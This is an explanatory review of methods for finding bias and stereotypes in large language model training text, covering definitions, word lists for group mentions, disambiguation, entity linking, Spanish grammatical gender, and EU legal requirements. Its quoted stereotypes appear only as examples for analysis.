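# Finding Bias and Stereotypes in the Text That Trains Large Language Models

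## What counts as bias in a training corpus?

A training corpus is the text from which a large language model learns, usually web pages, news, books and encyclopedia articles. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) gives a size range of hundreds of millions to trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Such text mentions some groups of people far more often than others, and some of its sentences state stereotypes or insults. Bias detection in a corpus means finding and measuring these patterns in the text itself, before or apart from any test of the model trained on it.

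Training normally has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns language in general from the whole corpus. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller dataset to fit it to a task or subject area. Either dataset can carry bias, and the same detection methods apply to both. The distinction matters more when interpreting experiments that test whether cleaner text gives a fairer model. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) observe in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* that, because pretraining is expensive, researchers mostly run these experiments by fine-tuning an already pretrained model on the cleaned text. The resulting model still retains what it learned in pretraining.

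### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from ISO/IEC, two international standards bodies. It defines bias as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups" compared with others, where treatment includes perception and representation as well as decisions. Bias in this sense is not necessarily harmful. A program that sorts loan applications has to treat some differently from others. A self-driving car that consistently mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants is also biased, but the mistake is harmless if the car avoids both. ISO/IEC use a separate word, fairness, for the effects on people, and they don't define it because it varies so much between cultures and contexts.

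Data bias is narrower. It covers properties of data that, "if unaddressed", produce AI systems that work "better or worse for different groups", where a group is any subset of objects linked by shared characteristics. Strictly, nobody can establish data bias from the text alone under this definition, because a skew in the text qualifies only if it would make some system work better for some groups than for others. Researchers who study corpora rarely prove this first. They measure the skew and either assume that it matters or hope to show later that it does.

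Researchers group people by a sensitive attribute. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives race, gender, sexual orientation, age, religion and disability as examples. Gallegos and colleagues use the term "protected attribute" for much the same thing. Researchers must also decide which groups each attribute contains. Görge and colleagues use two groups for gender (female and male), three for age (young, middle-aged and old) and five for religion (Buddhism, Christianity, Hinduism, Islam and Judaism). They recognise non-binary genders but leave them out for practical reasons, and they call the age bands somewhat artificial. These choices affect the results because a corpus analysis cannot report on a group that its design omits.

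A group label is a word that refers to a group or to a person as one of its members, such as "women", "she" or "Buddhist". Many papers call it a category label. "Nurse" names an occupation, so it is not a group label for women, even if most nurses are women.

In this literature, model bias mostly means bias in the outputs of a model trained on the data. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the term can refer either to bias that appears in a model or to bias that originates there. ISO/IEC do not include the term among their definitions, but they list it under bias from engineering decisions, which is closer to the second meaning. This report uses the first meaning, so a model that repeats a stereotype from its corpus shows model bias even though the stereotype did not originate in the model.

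### One sentence or the whole dataset

Some kinds of data bias are visible in a single sentence, while others exist only in the aggregate and can be present even if no sentence is objectionable on its own. Görge and colleagues sort sixteen types by where an analyst would have to look. The table gives their types with shortened definitions.

| Type of data bias | What it is | Where it can be measured |
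|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and toxicity | Language that attacks or threatens a group, or stirs up hatred or violence against it | Single sentence or word |
| Derogatory language | Slurs and insults that denigrate a group | Single sentence or word |
| Exclusionary norms | Wording that treats the dominant group as the normal case | Single sentence or word |
| Erasure | A group's language or experience left out or made invisible | Single sentence or word |
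| Prejudice | A negative feeling towards a group and its members | Single sentence or word |
| Explicit stereotype | A stated belief about a group's probable traits or behaviour | Single sentence or word |
| Implicit stereotype | A link between a group and an attribute that individual sentences do not state | Whole dataset |
| Embedding bias | An unwanted association between embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a model | Whole dataset |
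| Lexical bias | Words on some topic, such as family, that go with one group more than with others | Whole dataset |
| Representation bias | Unequal presence of groups | Whole dataset |
| Population bias | A mismatch with the target population | Whole dataset |
| Coverage bias | Uneven visibility of topics or entities | Whole dataset |
| Content production bias | Differences in wording and structure between the texts of different users | Whole dataset |
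| Temporal bias | Text from an earlier period | Whole dataset |
| Language bias | Dominance of languages in which text is plentiful | Whole dataset |
| Label bias | Inaccurate or inadequate labels on the data | Labels |

The types of bias in the table overlap. Toxic language often contains an explicit stereotype, and fixing one type can reduce or worsen another. The place of erasure in the table also seems debatable. Gallegos and colleagues illustrate it with "All lives matter" as a reply to "Black lives matter", which a reader can point to in a text. But the clearest case of erasure is a corpus that hardly mentions a group at all, which a reader can't see in any single sentence.

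Representation bias and population bias are easy to confuse, partly because papers use the names differently. Shahbazi and colleagues say "representation bias" when data under-represent part of a target population, which is nearer to what Görge and colleagues call population bias. This reference follows Görge and colleagues in using representation bias for a departure from an equal split between groups, and population bias for a departure from the groups' real shares. In an example from Shahbazi and colleagues, pregnant people make up 5% of the adults whom a medical dataset is meant to describe. If 5% of the records concern pregnant people, the dataset has no population bias on this point, but it has a large representation bias. Neither standard is simply the right one. Even when the data match the population, a model trained on them is still likely to be less reliable for pregnant patients,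 because it has fewer examples of them to learn from.

### Five test sentences

Short sentences show where the definitions hold and where they need help.

Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings*, class "Asians are good at math" as a stereotype even though it is praise. They worry that people may treat a person in ways that lead that person to confirm the expectation. The definition in Görge and colleagues, which refers to beliefs about probable traits, also covers the sentence. Gallegos and colleagues, however, define stereotyping as a *negative* and generally fixed abstraction about a group. Under their definition, the sentence is not a stereotype, and a detector that flags it has made a mistake.

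"On average, women live longer than men" is a true statement comparing two groups. It also attributes a probable trait to women, so the wording in Görge and colleagues does not obviously exclude it. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for passages in news that trigger cognitive biases, would exclude it because it exempts statistical claims with a proper hedge such as "on average". Its trigger for stereotyping is the unqualified generalisation. Shejole and Bhattacharyya similarly put factual statements without overgeneralisation in a separate class, "information". If "on average" is removed, most readers would still hear the sentence as a harmless remark about averages, but it has the same grammar as "Women are bad drivers", so a detector that goes by grammatical form alone will flag it.

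Gallegos and colleagues give "I hate Latinos" as an example of toxicity, and it also fits the definition of prejudice. It attributes no trait to anybody, so a stereotype detector should not flag it, and a corpus screened by such a detector can still be full of hatred. Conversely, a single slur can convey a whole set of contemptuous expectations about how women behave without stating them.

Shejole and Bhattacharyya call a sentence such as "Football players are weak" an anti-stereotype, an overgeneralisation that runs against what a society expects. It has the same form as a stereotype, so telling the two apart requires knowing what people in a given society believe about football players. Their definition therefore has four parts: the target group, the attribute, the relation between them, and the community that holds the belief. The same sentence can change from an anti-stereotype to a stereotype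 when the corpus comes from another country.

The sentence "He is a software developer" is fine by itself. But a corpus that contains ten thousand sentences like it and only a few hundred with "she" associates men with software, which is an implicit stereotype. The surplus of "he" also adds to representation bias. A filter that checks one sentence at a time can't detect either problem, and deleting this particular sentence would make no sense.

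### The objection that nobody defines the word

An influential criticism of this field is that it measures bias without defining it. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in systems that process language. It found that 16% gave only a vague motivation or none, and that 32% rested on no apparent ethical concern, often treating bias as a problem of system performance. Thirty papers cited the unfair allocation of things like jobs or credit as a reason for their work, but only four proposed a technique that dealt with it. The survey left out papers that use language technology to measure social bias in text, so its percentages do not describe corpus studies, though the same criticism can be made of them.

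It does not seem to have had much effect. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers from four leading venues over ten years and found that 155 of them (82%) gave no working definition of bias. The number of those published in the last five years is given as 94 in the abstract but 74 in the introduction. A review of a narrower literature, *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025), found a concrete definition in 75% of papers. The gap is probably due in part to what the reviewers count as a definition. Ghosh and Wilson do not accept a purely mathematical one, and many of the papers they fault offer a formula.

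A formula specifies what gets counted more exactly than most prose does, but it does not explain why the counts should be equal or who is worse off when they are not. Without that explanation, a reader cannot tell whether a change in the number is an improvement. Blodgett and colleagues show that when the explanation is missing, the label "racial bias" covers different problems, including unpleasant associations with African American names and the tendency of toxicity detectors to rate tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first problem concerns text about a group, while the second concerns text by its members. A corpus tool that counts group labels can detect only the first kind, because people seldom label themselves as they write.

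The definition of bias determines what counts as an error by a detector. Flagging "Asians are good at math" is correct under one published definition and a false alarm under another, so two teams could run the same program on the same corpus and correctly report different accuracy. Comparisons between detectors mean little until it is clear that they were evaluated under the same definition.

### Who requires such checks

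The European Union's AI Act is the main legal source of a duty to look for bias in training data. The European Commission's *Article 10*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to examine training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers must also take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" these biases. The data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. That last requirement is closer to avoiding population bias than to an equal split between groups, so a corpus could score badly for representation bias and still comply.

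The duty applies only to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants, so it does not cover every language model. It is also not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for those that fall under EU product legislation.

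The same amendment did change the rule on sensitive personal data. Checking for bias may require information on ethnic origin or religion, for example, which EU data protection law restricts. Article 10(5) of the original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data for this purpose in exceptional cases. The European Parliament and Council deleted that paragraph and moved the permission to a new Article 4a, which extends it to companies and authorities that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The developer of an ordinary language model can now rely on it. The conditions remain strict. The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate. No outside party may receive the data, and it must be deleted once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The article does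 not oblige the newly included parties to look for bias.

Developers of general-purpose models, which include most large language models, have disclosure duties instead. Article 53 of the Act requires them to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. They must also keep technical documentation for regulators, though some open-source models are exempt. This documentation must describe where the data came from, how they curated it and, where applicable, their methods for detecting identifiable biases. A developer can meet these duties without reporting how often the corpus mentions any group.

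### The order of work

Most corpus checks find the mentions of each group, count them, examine the sentences in which they occur, and act on the result, in roughly that order. Görge and colleagues' system follows this order closely. The user supplies the documents, a sensitive attribute and, for each group, a list of labels to search for. A language model can draft the lists, and a person checks them. The program splits the documents into sentences and notes where each one came from.

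It then marks every sentence that contains a listed label and counts the labels for each group. The Demographic Representation (DR) score uses these totals to measure how far the groups' shares of mentions are from an equal split. Next, language models check the marked sentences for explicit stereotypes and rate how strongly the wording conveys them. The program removes sentences that score above a chosen threshold. To even out the counts, it rewrites some of the remaining sentences through counterfactual data augmentation, which swaps one group's labels for another's ("he" for "she", for example). Finally, it puts the remaining sentences back into their documents in the original order.

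The arrangement saves a great deal of computing because the stereotype detector runs only on sentences that mention a group. But it also makes both the group counts and the stereotype detection depend on the word list. If a sentence refers to women only by a slur that isn't on the list, it isn't counted as mentioning women and the detector never checks it, even if it states a crude stereotype.

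## How are mentions of a group found in text?

The usual method is keyword matching, the word-list search outlined above. Suppose the sensitive attribute is gender. The female list contains "she", "her", "woman", "women", "sister" and "queen", and the male list contains "he", "him", "his", "man", "men", "brother" and "king". Real lists are longer, but these are enough for an invented paragraph:

> Anna Weber has run the clinic since 2011. Last spring she hired two women and a man. They now see most of the patients. A plastic king penguin stands by the door, and his beak is chipped.

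The program splits the paragraph into four sentences and each sentence into words. It finds no matches in the first and third sentences. The second contains "she" and "women" from the female list and "man" from the male list, and the fourth contains "king" and "his" from the male list. The program counts two female mentions and three male ones, and flags the second and fourth sentences as relevant.

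A person would count differently. The fourth sentence is about a plastic bird, so both of its hits are false matches. The first sentence mentions a woman only by name, which a list of group labels can't match. "They" in the third refers to three people, two of them women. So the program reports a male majority in a paragraph mostly about women. It also counts words rather than people. "Two women" adds one to the female total, while an article that refers to one minister as "she" forty times adds forty.

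Such errors distort each group's share of the total when they affect some groups more than others, which is likely because each group has its own vocabulary. If the program misses a tenth of every group's mentions, the shares stay the same. Extending the word lists reduces the number of missed mentions, but the words left to add tend to be rare or ambiguous, and the ambiguous ones produce more false matches.

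### Where the lists came from

Researchers originally made many of the lists now in use to measure bias in word embeddings. An embedding model represents each word as a point in a space of a hundred or more dimensions, so that words with similar contexts lie close together. Antoniak and Mimno (2021) report in *Bad Seeds* that later work borrows most often from two early tests. In one of them, from 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues took pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she" and drew a vector from the midpoint of each pair to each of its two words. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. If one direction explains most of the variation, it serves as a gender axis. The position of a word such as "programmer" on that axis shows which gender the embedding associates it with.

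The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017, uses four sets of words. Two are targets, X and Y, for example words for the arts and words for science. The other two are attributes, A and B, for example female and male words. For a single word w, the association is

s(w, A, B) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B,

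where similarity means the cosine of the angle between two word vectors. The test adds up s for all the words in X, subtracts the sum for Y, and compares the result with what random re-divisions of the target words would give. Caliskan and colleagues took prompts from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment, and used US census and labour statistics as well.

A few clear words per group can be enough for either test, because the words only have to define a direction. A count of mentions has to cover the ways people refer to the group, so a word can be useful for one purpose and harmful for the other. Görge and colleagues point out that a widely reused list of 222 gender pairs includes "cow" and "bull". These words may well help to locate a gender axis, since they differ in sex just as "woman" and "man" do, but searching for them would count references to cattle as mentions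 of people.

That list probably goes back to Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*. To train embeddings that confine gender to one reserved dimension, they sorted the vocabulary into words that are male by definition, female by definition, or neutral, using definitions from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Others took the seed words from the *gn glove* code repository. *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) reused them for another embedding method and reports 223 for each gender. *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling* (2023) used the pairs to swap gendered words in training text, and added first names from US Social Security statistics. Görge and colleagues kept 171 of the 222 pairs after checking them against their own criteria for a group label.

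Other lists have similar faults. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) prints a list, also meant for swapping words, that pairs "boars" with "sows", the singular "baron" with the plural "baronesses", and "manager" with "manageress". If someone used this list for counting, every woman described as a "manager" in the corpus would count as a man.

Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) made a more careful list in *I'm sorry to hear that*. Their HolisticBias dataset has 594 descriptors in American English, divided among 13 characteristics such as ability, nationality and socioeconomic class. The team first wrote down the terms they could think of, then picked more from each term's 50 nearest neighbours in an embedding model and from WordNet's synonyms and antonyms. Finally, more than two dozen people, including specialists in the language of disability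 and members of Black, Latinx and LGBTQ+ communities, commented and added terms. The list is open to further suggestions.

This probably gives HolisticBias better coverage than a list written by one research team alone. However, Smith and colleagues meant the descriptors for test sentences such as "Hi! I am a Catholic grandmother", where the template guarantees that the descriptor applies to a person. In a corpus, the same words may not describe a person at all. For example, "pan" is one of the descriptors for sexual orientation, but on the web it far more often means a cooking pan. Other descriptors, such as "in the Army", are several words long, so a program that checks one word at a time will miss them.

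### How far the choice of list moves the result

Antoniak and Mimno gathered 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, seven extracted words from a corpus, six borrowed from the social sciences, and two asked crowd workers. Some papers did more than one of these. The papers often documented their lists poorly. In several cases Antoniak and Mimno could not tell which list belonged to which experiment, and for one paper they never found the full list.

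To see what difference the lists make, they trained embeddings on four fairly small collections: *New York Times* articles, Wikipedia articles, Goodreads reviews of romance novels, and Goodreads reviews of history and biography books. They repeated the training on 20 random resamples of each collection so they could separate the effect of a list from chance.

In one experiment, a hypothetical scholar wants to know whether reviewers write more negatively about women in one genre than in another. The experiment measured how close each of several published lists of words for women was to the average of a set of unpleasant words. All the lists produced similar results in romance reviews, but the results varied widely in history and biography reviews. The scholar would therefore find a clear difference between the genres with some lists and no noticeable difference with others. One of the lists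 began with "baker", "counselor", "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite". These words are not labels for women as a group, and anyone who uses them to measure stereotypes has already built stereotypes into the measurement.

Another experiment tested whether two lists meant to represent different groups can be told apart. Antoniak and Mimno ranked the whole vocabulary along the axis defined by a pair of lists, took the average rank of each list, and scaled the difference to run from 0 to 1. They call the result coherence. On the Wikipedia articles, with an axis computed as in WEAT, a pair of gender lists of family words ("sister" and "mother" against "brother" and "father") scored 0.909. Another gender pair, with words like "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" against "countryman", "fraternal" and "wizards", scored only 0.375. Lists of Black and white surnames scored 0.050. "Harris" and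 "Robinson" appear in both lists, because US census data do not separate the two groups by surname.

They also shuffled the word pairs, so that "he" might be paired with "mother". With the usual gender pairs, a single direction explained much more of the variation than any other, but with the shuffled pairs no direction dominated. For social class, the shuffled pairs explained more of the variation than the intended ones. Finally, they generated artificial word sets, each containing a random word and its four nearest neighbours. The more similar two sets were, the less variation their axis explained, with a correlation of −0.67.

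Only some of these problems affect counting. A count doesn't use pairs, so shuffling can't change it, and a word as rare as "sororal" changes a total very little. Poorly defined word lists do distort counts. A published list for ugliness contains "fat" and "wrinkled", and one for domestic work contains "mom" and "mum". If a researcher counts how often women are mentioned together with words for domestic work, the second list guarantees that some cases will be found. Names that belong to two groups have a similar effect, because each mention is counted for both.

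A year later, van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) repeated the study in *[Re] Badder Seeds*. Antoniak and Mimno had released the word lists but not the code, so the new team wrote its own and emailed Antoniak many times about missing details. They could not reproduce the original vocabulary sizes. They also found inconsistent statements about the cutoff for dropping rare words, so they ran the analysis with three cutoffs. Even so, they reproduced the main findings. Different published lists for women again gave very different values, and shuffling the gender pairs again made the axis less distinct.

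The finding about similar sets was replicated less consistently. Antoniak and Mimno had reported the same trend for their other collections, but van der Togt and colleagues found it only in the Wikipedia and newspaper articles. In the Goodreads reviews it was almost absent or slightly reversed. There is therefore good evidence that results depend on the list, but weaker evidence for a general rule that predicts how well a list will work on a new corpus from the list's features. It is safer to measure with more than one list, as Antoniak and Mimno recommend.

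### Checking the sense of a matched word

The word "blind" belongs on any list for disability but also appears in "blind date", a problem that a better list can't solve. Word sense disambiguation addresses it after the match by identifying which meaning the word has. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, built a version for web text as the first half of a system that then classifies regard.

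They began with 97 keywords in ten classes, including nationality, religion, disability and race or ethnicity. For each keyword they wrote a gloss, a short description of the meaning they wanted. The gloss for "asian" is "a person of asian race/ethnicity". Earlier systems took their glosses from WordNet, but WordNet doesn't have separate entries for "Asian" when it describes people ("a group of Asian visitors") and when it describes other things ("traditional Asian cuisine"), a distinction needed for counting mentions of people.

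Next they drew 1,000 sentences for each keyword from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. They asked a large language model, Mixtral-8x22B, whether each sentence used the keyword in the sense given by the gloss. They then used the resulting labelled examples, about 97,000 in total, to train RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model. RoBERTa takes the sentence, the keyword and the gloss as input and outputs yes or no. After this training, only RoBERTa has to run on the corpus.

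Udagawa and colleagues checked the result with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two judges for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The kappa between the large and small models averaged about 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each model accepted half of the matches, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and a kappa of 0.59 would mean that they agreed on about 80% of the sentences. People also labelled sentences for a small set of keywords. Their kappa with one another and with the models was between 0.56 and 0.70, which is why Udagawa and colleagues describe their models as near the human level.

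That description is fair, but the human level here is not high. People disagree about whether "a Muslim school" or "Black neighbourhoods" mentions persons, and the gloss does not settle it. Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge that some cases may be truly ambiguous and that the small model still struggles with several keywords. The 0.59 also measures how well the small model imitates the large one, so it does not measure mistakes that both make. Kappa does not distinguish false matches from wrongly rejected mentions, but a corpus analyst needs to know which is more common for each group.

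The larger limitation is that disambiguation can only remove matches, so it cannot recover the many mentions that the 97 keywords miss. The list has no keywords for age and omits many nationalities and disabilities.

### People mentioned by name

Finding a name like Anna Weber, in the invented paragraph, requires a different method. The simplest is a list of first names with the gender each usually indicates, like the one *Trade-Offs Between Fairness and Privacy in Language Modeling* took from Social Security data. Such a list works tolerably for gender in the country the data come from. Name lists can work badly for race, as shown by the overlapping surnames in the lists Antoniak and Mimno tested.

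Entity linking looks the person up instead of guessing from the name. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, used it to prepare an audit of the filters that remove harmful text. They found people's names in 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl with a named-entity recogniser, a program that marks names in text and sorts them into types. They then searched for each name in Wikidata, the public database connected with Wikipedia, and retrieved the person's gender and country of birth. They also matched labels, such as words for nationalities and gender identities, against lists drawn from Wikidata.

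Entity linking, which matches names to Wikidata entries, finds mentions that no list of group labels could. "Angela Merkel opened the factory" contains no label for women or Germans, but Wikidata records that Merkel is a woman and German. The method will find politicians, athletes and singers but mostly miss people without a Wikidata entry, such as the owner of a local clinic. If men make up a larger share of the famous people in a corpus than of the private individuals, entity linking will overstate the share of men. Many people also share common names, so a search may return the wrong person. Stranisci and colleagues dropped ambiguous mentions, which reduces both errors and coverage.

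A person's database entry may also have little to do with the sentence that mentions them. Freddie Mercury was born in Zanzibar, so if people are grouped by country of birth, an article about his band, Queen, would count as a mention of East Africa. That is right for some purposes, but a reader of the article, or a model trained on it, may learn nothing about East Africans.

### Languages with grammatical gender

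English keyword matching relies on few nouns having a gender, but in Spanish every noun has one. "El coche" (the car) is masculine and "la mesa" (the table) is feminine, so counting masculine and feminine words would mostly count words that don't refer to people. A list of words for people would need both forms of nearly every occupation and role in the language.

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find words for people in Spanish and in Valencian, a Romance language of eastern Spain. Each query contains one sentence and some worked examples, and the model lists every noun and pronoun in the sentence, whether it refers to a person, and its grammatical gender. In "La enfermera va al hospital" (the nurse goes to the hospital), "enfermera" is a feminine word for a person and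 "hospital" is a masculine word for a thing, so only "enfermera" is counted. The final measure is the ratio of masculine to feminine words for people.

To validate the method, the team labelled 100 sentences in each language by hand and ran each of five models on them five times. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, reached an F-score of 90.24% for Spanish and 84.43% for Valencian. The F-score combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds. The results hardly varied between runs. The test was small, though, and the Spanish sentences all came from European Parliament debates, which are tidier than most web text.

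The masculine plural is harder to classify. "Los profesores" can mean male teachers or teachers in general, and Derner and colleagues count it as male in either case. They justify this by arguing that using the masculine for mixed groups makes women less visible, and that official guidelines now prefer naming both genders, as in "profesores y profesoras". *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) objects that the method confuses grammatical gender with social gender.

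The objection is correct for words that refer to people, but not for words like "car" and "table", which the method excludes. The model identifies the word's grammatical gender, and no step checks whether the people are men. "La persona" (the person) counts as feminine even when the person is a man. Derner and colleagues say that such words make up 5.8% of their Spanish data. They do not report a comparable share for masculine plurals that cover everyone, which would matter more.

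Derner and colleagues found almost four masculine words for every feminine one in samples of Spanish text from the European Parliament. For the English versions of the same sentences, they used a list of nine words for each gender and found a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. The English list does not include "teachers", while the Spanish method counts the same teachers as men, so they are right to warn against comparing the two ratios directly. The Spanish ratio is best read as a measure of how often masculine forms refer to people. Estimating how often the text mentions men would require a third category for masculine forms that may include women.

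The method also leaves out adjectives, because their gender usually depends on a noun that the model has already counted. But some sentences have no such noun, since Spanish speakers normally omit the subject pronoun. In "Está cansada" (she is tired), only the adjective shows that the person is a woman, so the method misses this mention. Derner and Batistic (2025) have adapted the approach to Czech and Slovenian, though they applied it to stories written by language models and not to a training corpus.

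### Pronouns and overlapping groups

All of these systems process each sentence more or less in isolation, so they can miss a group that is named in one sentence and referred to by a pronoun in the next. Görge and colleagues give the example "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers." Their program flags the first sentence, which is harmless, and skips the second, which contains the stereotype. The problem is smaller for gender than for other attributes because "he" and "she" are on the lists. In "Our neighbour is a Buddhist. She never raises her voice", a count by religion includes only the first sentence because "she" doesn't indicate religion.

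Coreference resolution is the standard tool for linking words that refer to the same person or thing, such as "she" in one sentence and "the Buddhist" in the sentence before. Developers already use it when they swap gendered words. *It's All in the Name* (2019) describes Lu and colleagues' version of *Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, which swaps words from a list of 124 pairs but uses coreference to leave a word unchanged if it refers to a named person. Without that check, a text about Queen Elizabeth would call her a king.

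Coreference systems can have the same biases the analyst is looking for. Zhao and colleagues tested one on sentences in which a pronoun refers to someone in a given occupation. With standard embeddings, its F-score was 76.2% when the pronoun fitted the stereotype, as with a male chief executive, and 46.0% when it did not. Their gender-neutral embeddings only narrowed the gap. A corpus count based on such a system would miss many of the women executives, making them seem rarer than they are. The system dates from 2017 and newer ones may do much better, but anyone who uses one for counting should test it for this bias first.

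Counting mentions of each group separately does not show how often a corpus mentions people who belong to two groups at once. Stranisci and colleagues quote a web sentence about how audiences in the early 1970s reacted to a Black woman singing about sex. A count by gender records a mention of women, and a count by race records a mention of Black people, but neither records a mention of a Black woman. A search for sentences that contain both labels would wrongly include "a Black man and a white woman", so the program has to check that the two labels describe the same person.

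One way is to search for whole phrases. HolisticBias combines descriptors with nouns for people, placing them before or after the noun as the grammar requires. Its 459,758 test sentences use 26 templates, which implies nearly 18,000 such phrases. A search for them would catch "Catholic grandmother" but miss "my grandmother, who was raised Catholic". The number of sentences also falls quickly as groups get narrower. Stranisci and colleagues divided the world into 17 regions, and in more than 100,000 documents only ten of the regions reached 50 sentences. If they had also split each region by gender, even fewer groups would have had enough sentences to analyse.

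### What each method costs on a web corpus

| Method | What it finds | What it misses or gets wrong | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | Every listed word | Names and unlisted labels; counts words in the wrong sense | A lookup for each word |
| Matching with disambiguation | Listed words in the intended sense | Everything the list misses; some ambiguous uses | One run of a small model for each match |
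| Entity linking | Named people with a database entry | Private individuals; people with common names | Name recognition on all text, and a database search for each person |
| Classification by a large language model | Nouns and pronouns for people, without a list | Gender shown only by an adjective; masculine plurals that include women | One query to a large model for each sentence |

Querying a large model about every sentence is impractical for a large corpus. The Valencian corpora that Derner and colleagues studied contain over 1.3 billion tokens. At 25 tokens per sentence, classifying every sentence would take more than 50 million queries. Derner and colleagues classified 6,000 sentences. Udagawa and colleagues needed the large model only for the training examples, and could then run the small one on sentences from more than three million documents.

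A sample can give a rough estimate of a ratio. Two samples of 1,000 sentences from the bulletin of the University of Alicante gave 2.21 and 2.88 masculine words for each feminine one, so a difference of that size between two corpora could be due to chance. Filtering requires searching the whole corpus, because a developer who wants to remove stereotypes has to find the sentences that contain them. For most attributes, the realistic first step on a full web corpus is keyword matching, with a small model to check the matches.

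A large model or a person can still check the matching program by labeling a few hundred matched sentences for each group. The analyst can then estimate how many matches are false and whether the rate differs between groups. Missed mentions take more effort to estimate, because someone also has to go through a random sample of the sentences that the program did not match. For a group that the corpus seldom mentions, it may take thousands of these sentences to find a single missed mention.

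## Can a language model write the word list?

Writing word lists by hand is slow, and most published lists cover gender. Görge and colleagues needed lists for three age groups and five religions but found no long ones that covered them all, so they had a language model draft the lists and a person correct them. The procedure should work for any sensitive attribute, since little besides the examples in the prompt has to change.

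### Six criteria for a word

Görge and colleagues first set out what makes a word suitable. The examples below are theirs, except for the misspelling.

| Criterion | What the word must be | A word that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Category label | A term for a demographic group or for a person as its member | "cow", for women |
| Linguistically correct | Correctly spelled | "budhist" |
| Unambiguous | Exclusive to one group within the attribute | "parent", for middle-aged people |
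| Free of association | More than a job or trait that people connect with the group | "nurse", for women; "peaceful", for Buddhists |
| Simple | Not a label joined to a neutral word | "male developer" |
| Not a proper name | Not a personal name | "Markus", for Christians |

The fifth criterion prevents double counting, because a program that searches for both "male developer" and "male" would count the first phrase twice. The sixth excludes names because they are weak evidence. Someone called Jordan can be a man or a woman, and a man called Markus may not be a Christian, even though the name has Christian associations.

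Whether a word is ambiguous depends on the attribute. "Monk" clearly refers to a man but not necessarily to a Buddhist, since Christianity has monks too, so the word is on the final gender list but not on the Buddhist one.

The fourth criterion excludes much of what other keyword lists contain. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025), a study of bias in multilingual models, has a gender list that includes "nurse", "engineer" and "secretary" as well as "he" and "she". The occupations do limited harm if the list is only used to flag text that might involve gender. But to use the list for counting, someone would have to assign "nurse" to a group, and the stereotype would then be built into the count.

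Görge and colleagues also recommend that a list include the counterpart of each word where one exists ("bride" and "groom"), both singular and plural forms, and enough words that adding more no longer changes the bias score.

### From prompt to draft

The prompt defines a category label and gives eight rules, most of which restate the criteria. It then shows the model good and bad answers. For Muslims, the good answer is "muslim", "sunni", "shia", "moslem" and "ummah" (the worldwide Muslim community), and the bad one is "terrorist", "violent", "hostile" and "intolerant". For Christians, the bad answer includes "judgmental" and "homophobic". The prompt ends by naming the group and requesting at least 300 words, with plurals wherever possible.

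The prompt is not entirely consistent. Its definition says that a category label can be a name, while its seventh rule forbids names, and both use "Laura" as the example. Some of the prompt's good examples also break its rules. The good examples for Buddhists are "buddhist", "monk", "nun", "sangha", "laywoman" and "layman", but only "buddhist" is on the final list. Across the five religions, 18 of the 27 good examples are on the final lists. The reviewer rejected "monk" as ambiguous, though some of the others may have dropped out at an earlier step.

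Görge and colleagues ran the prompt 15 times for each group. A language model's output varies, so repetition brings in words that a single answer would miss. They merged the 15 answers, deleted duplicates and used further prompts to fill in missing counterparts and plurals. They then counted how often each word appeared in a corpus and removed any that never appeared. For gender, they used Small Heap. For age and religion, they used part of FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, because it has a broader range of labels for those two. Finally, they selected the top words for each group, and a person checked the selection against the six criteria.

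There are two ways to choose the top words. The first is to take the draft words that appear most often in the corpus. This worked for gender because the most common words on the draft lists, such as "he" and "she", are also among the clearest labels. For religion, it put vague words first: "community" ranked high for Christianity, while "protestant" ranked lower. General words outrank specific labels because the count covers every use of a word, and most uses of "community" on the web have nothing to do with a church.

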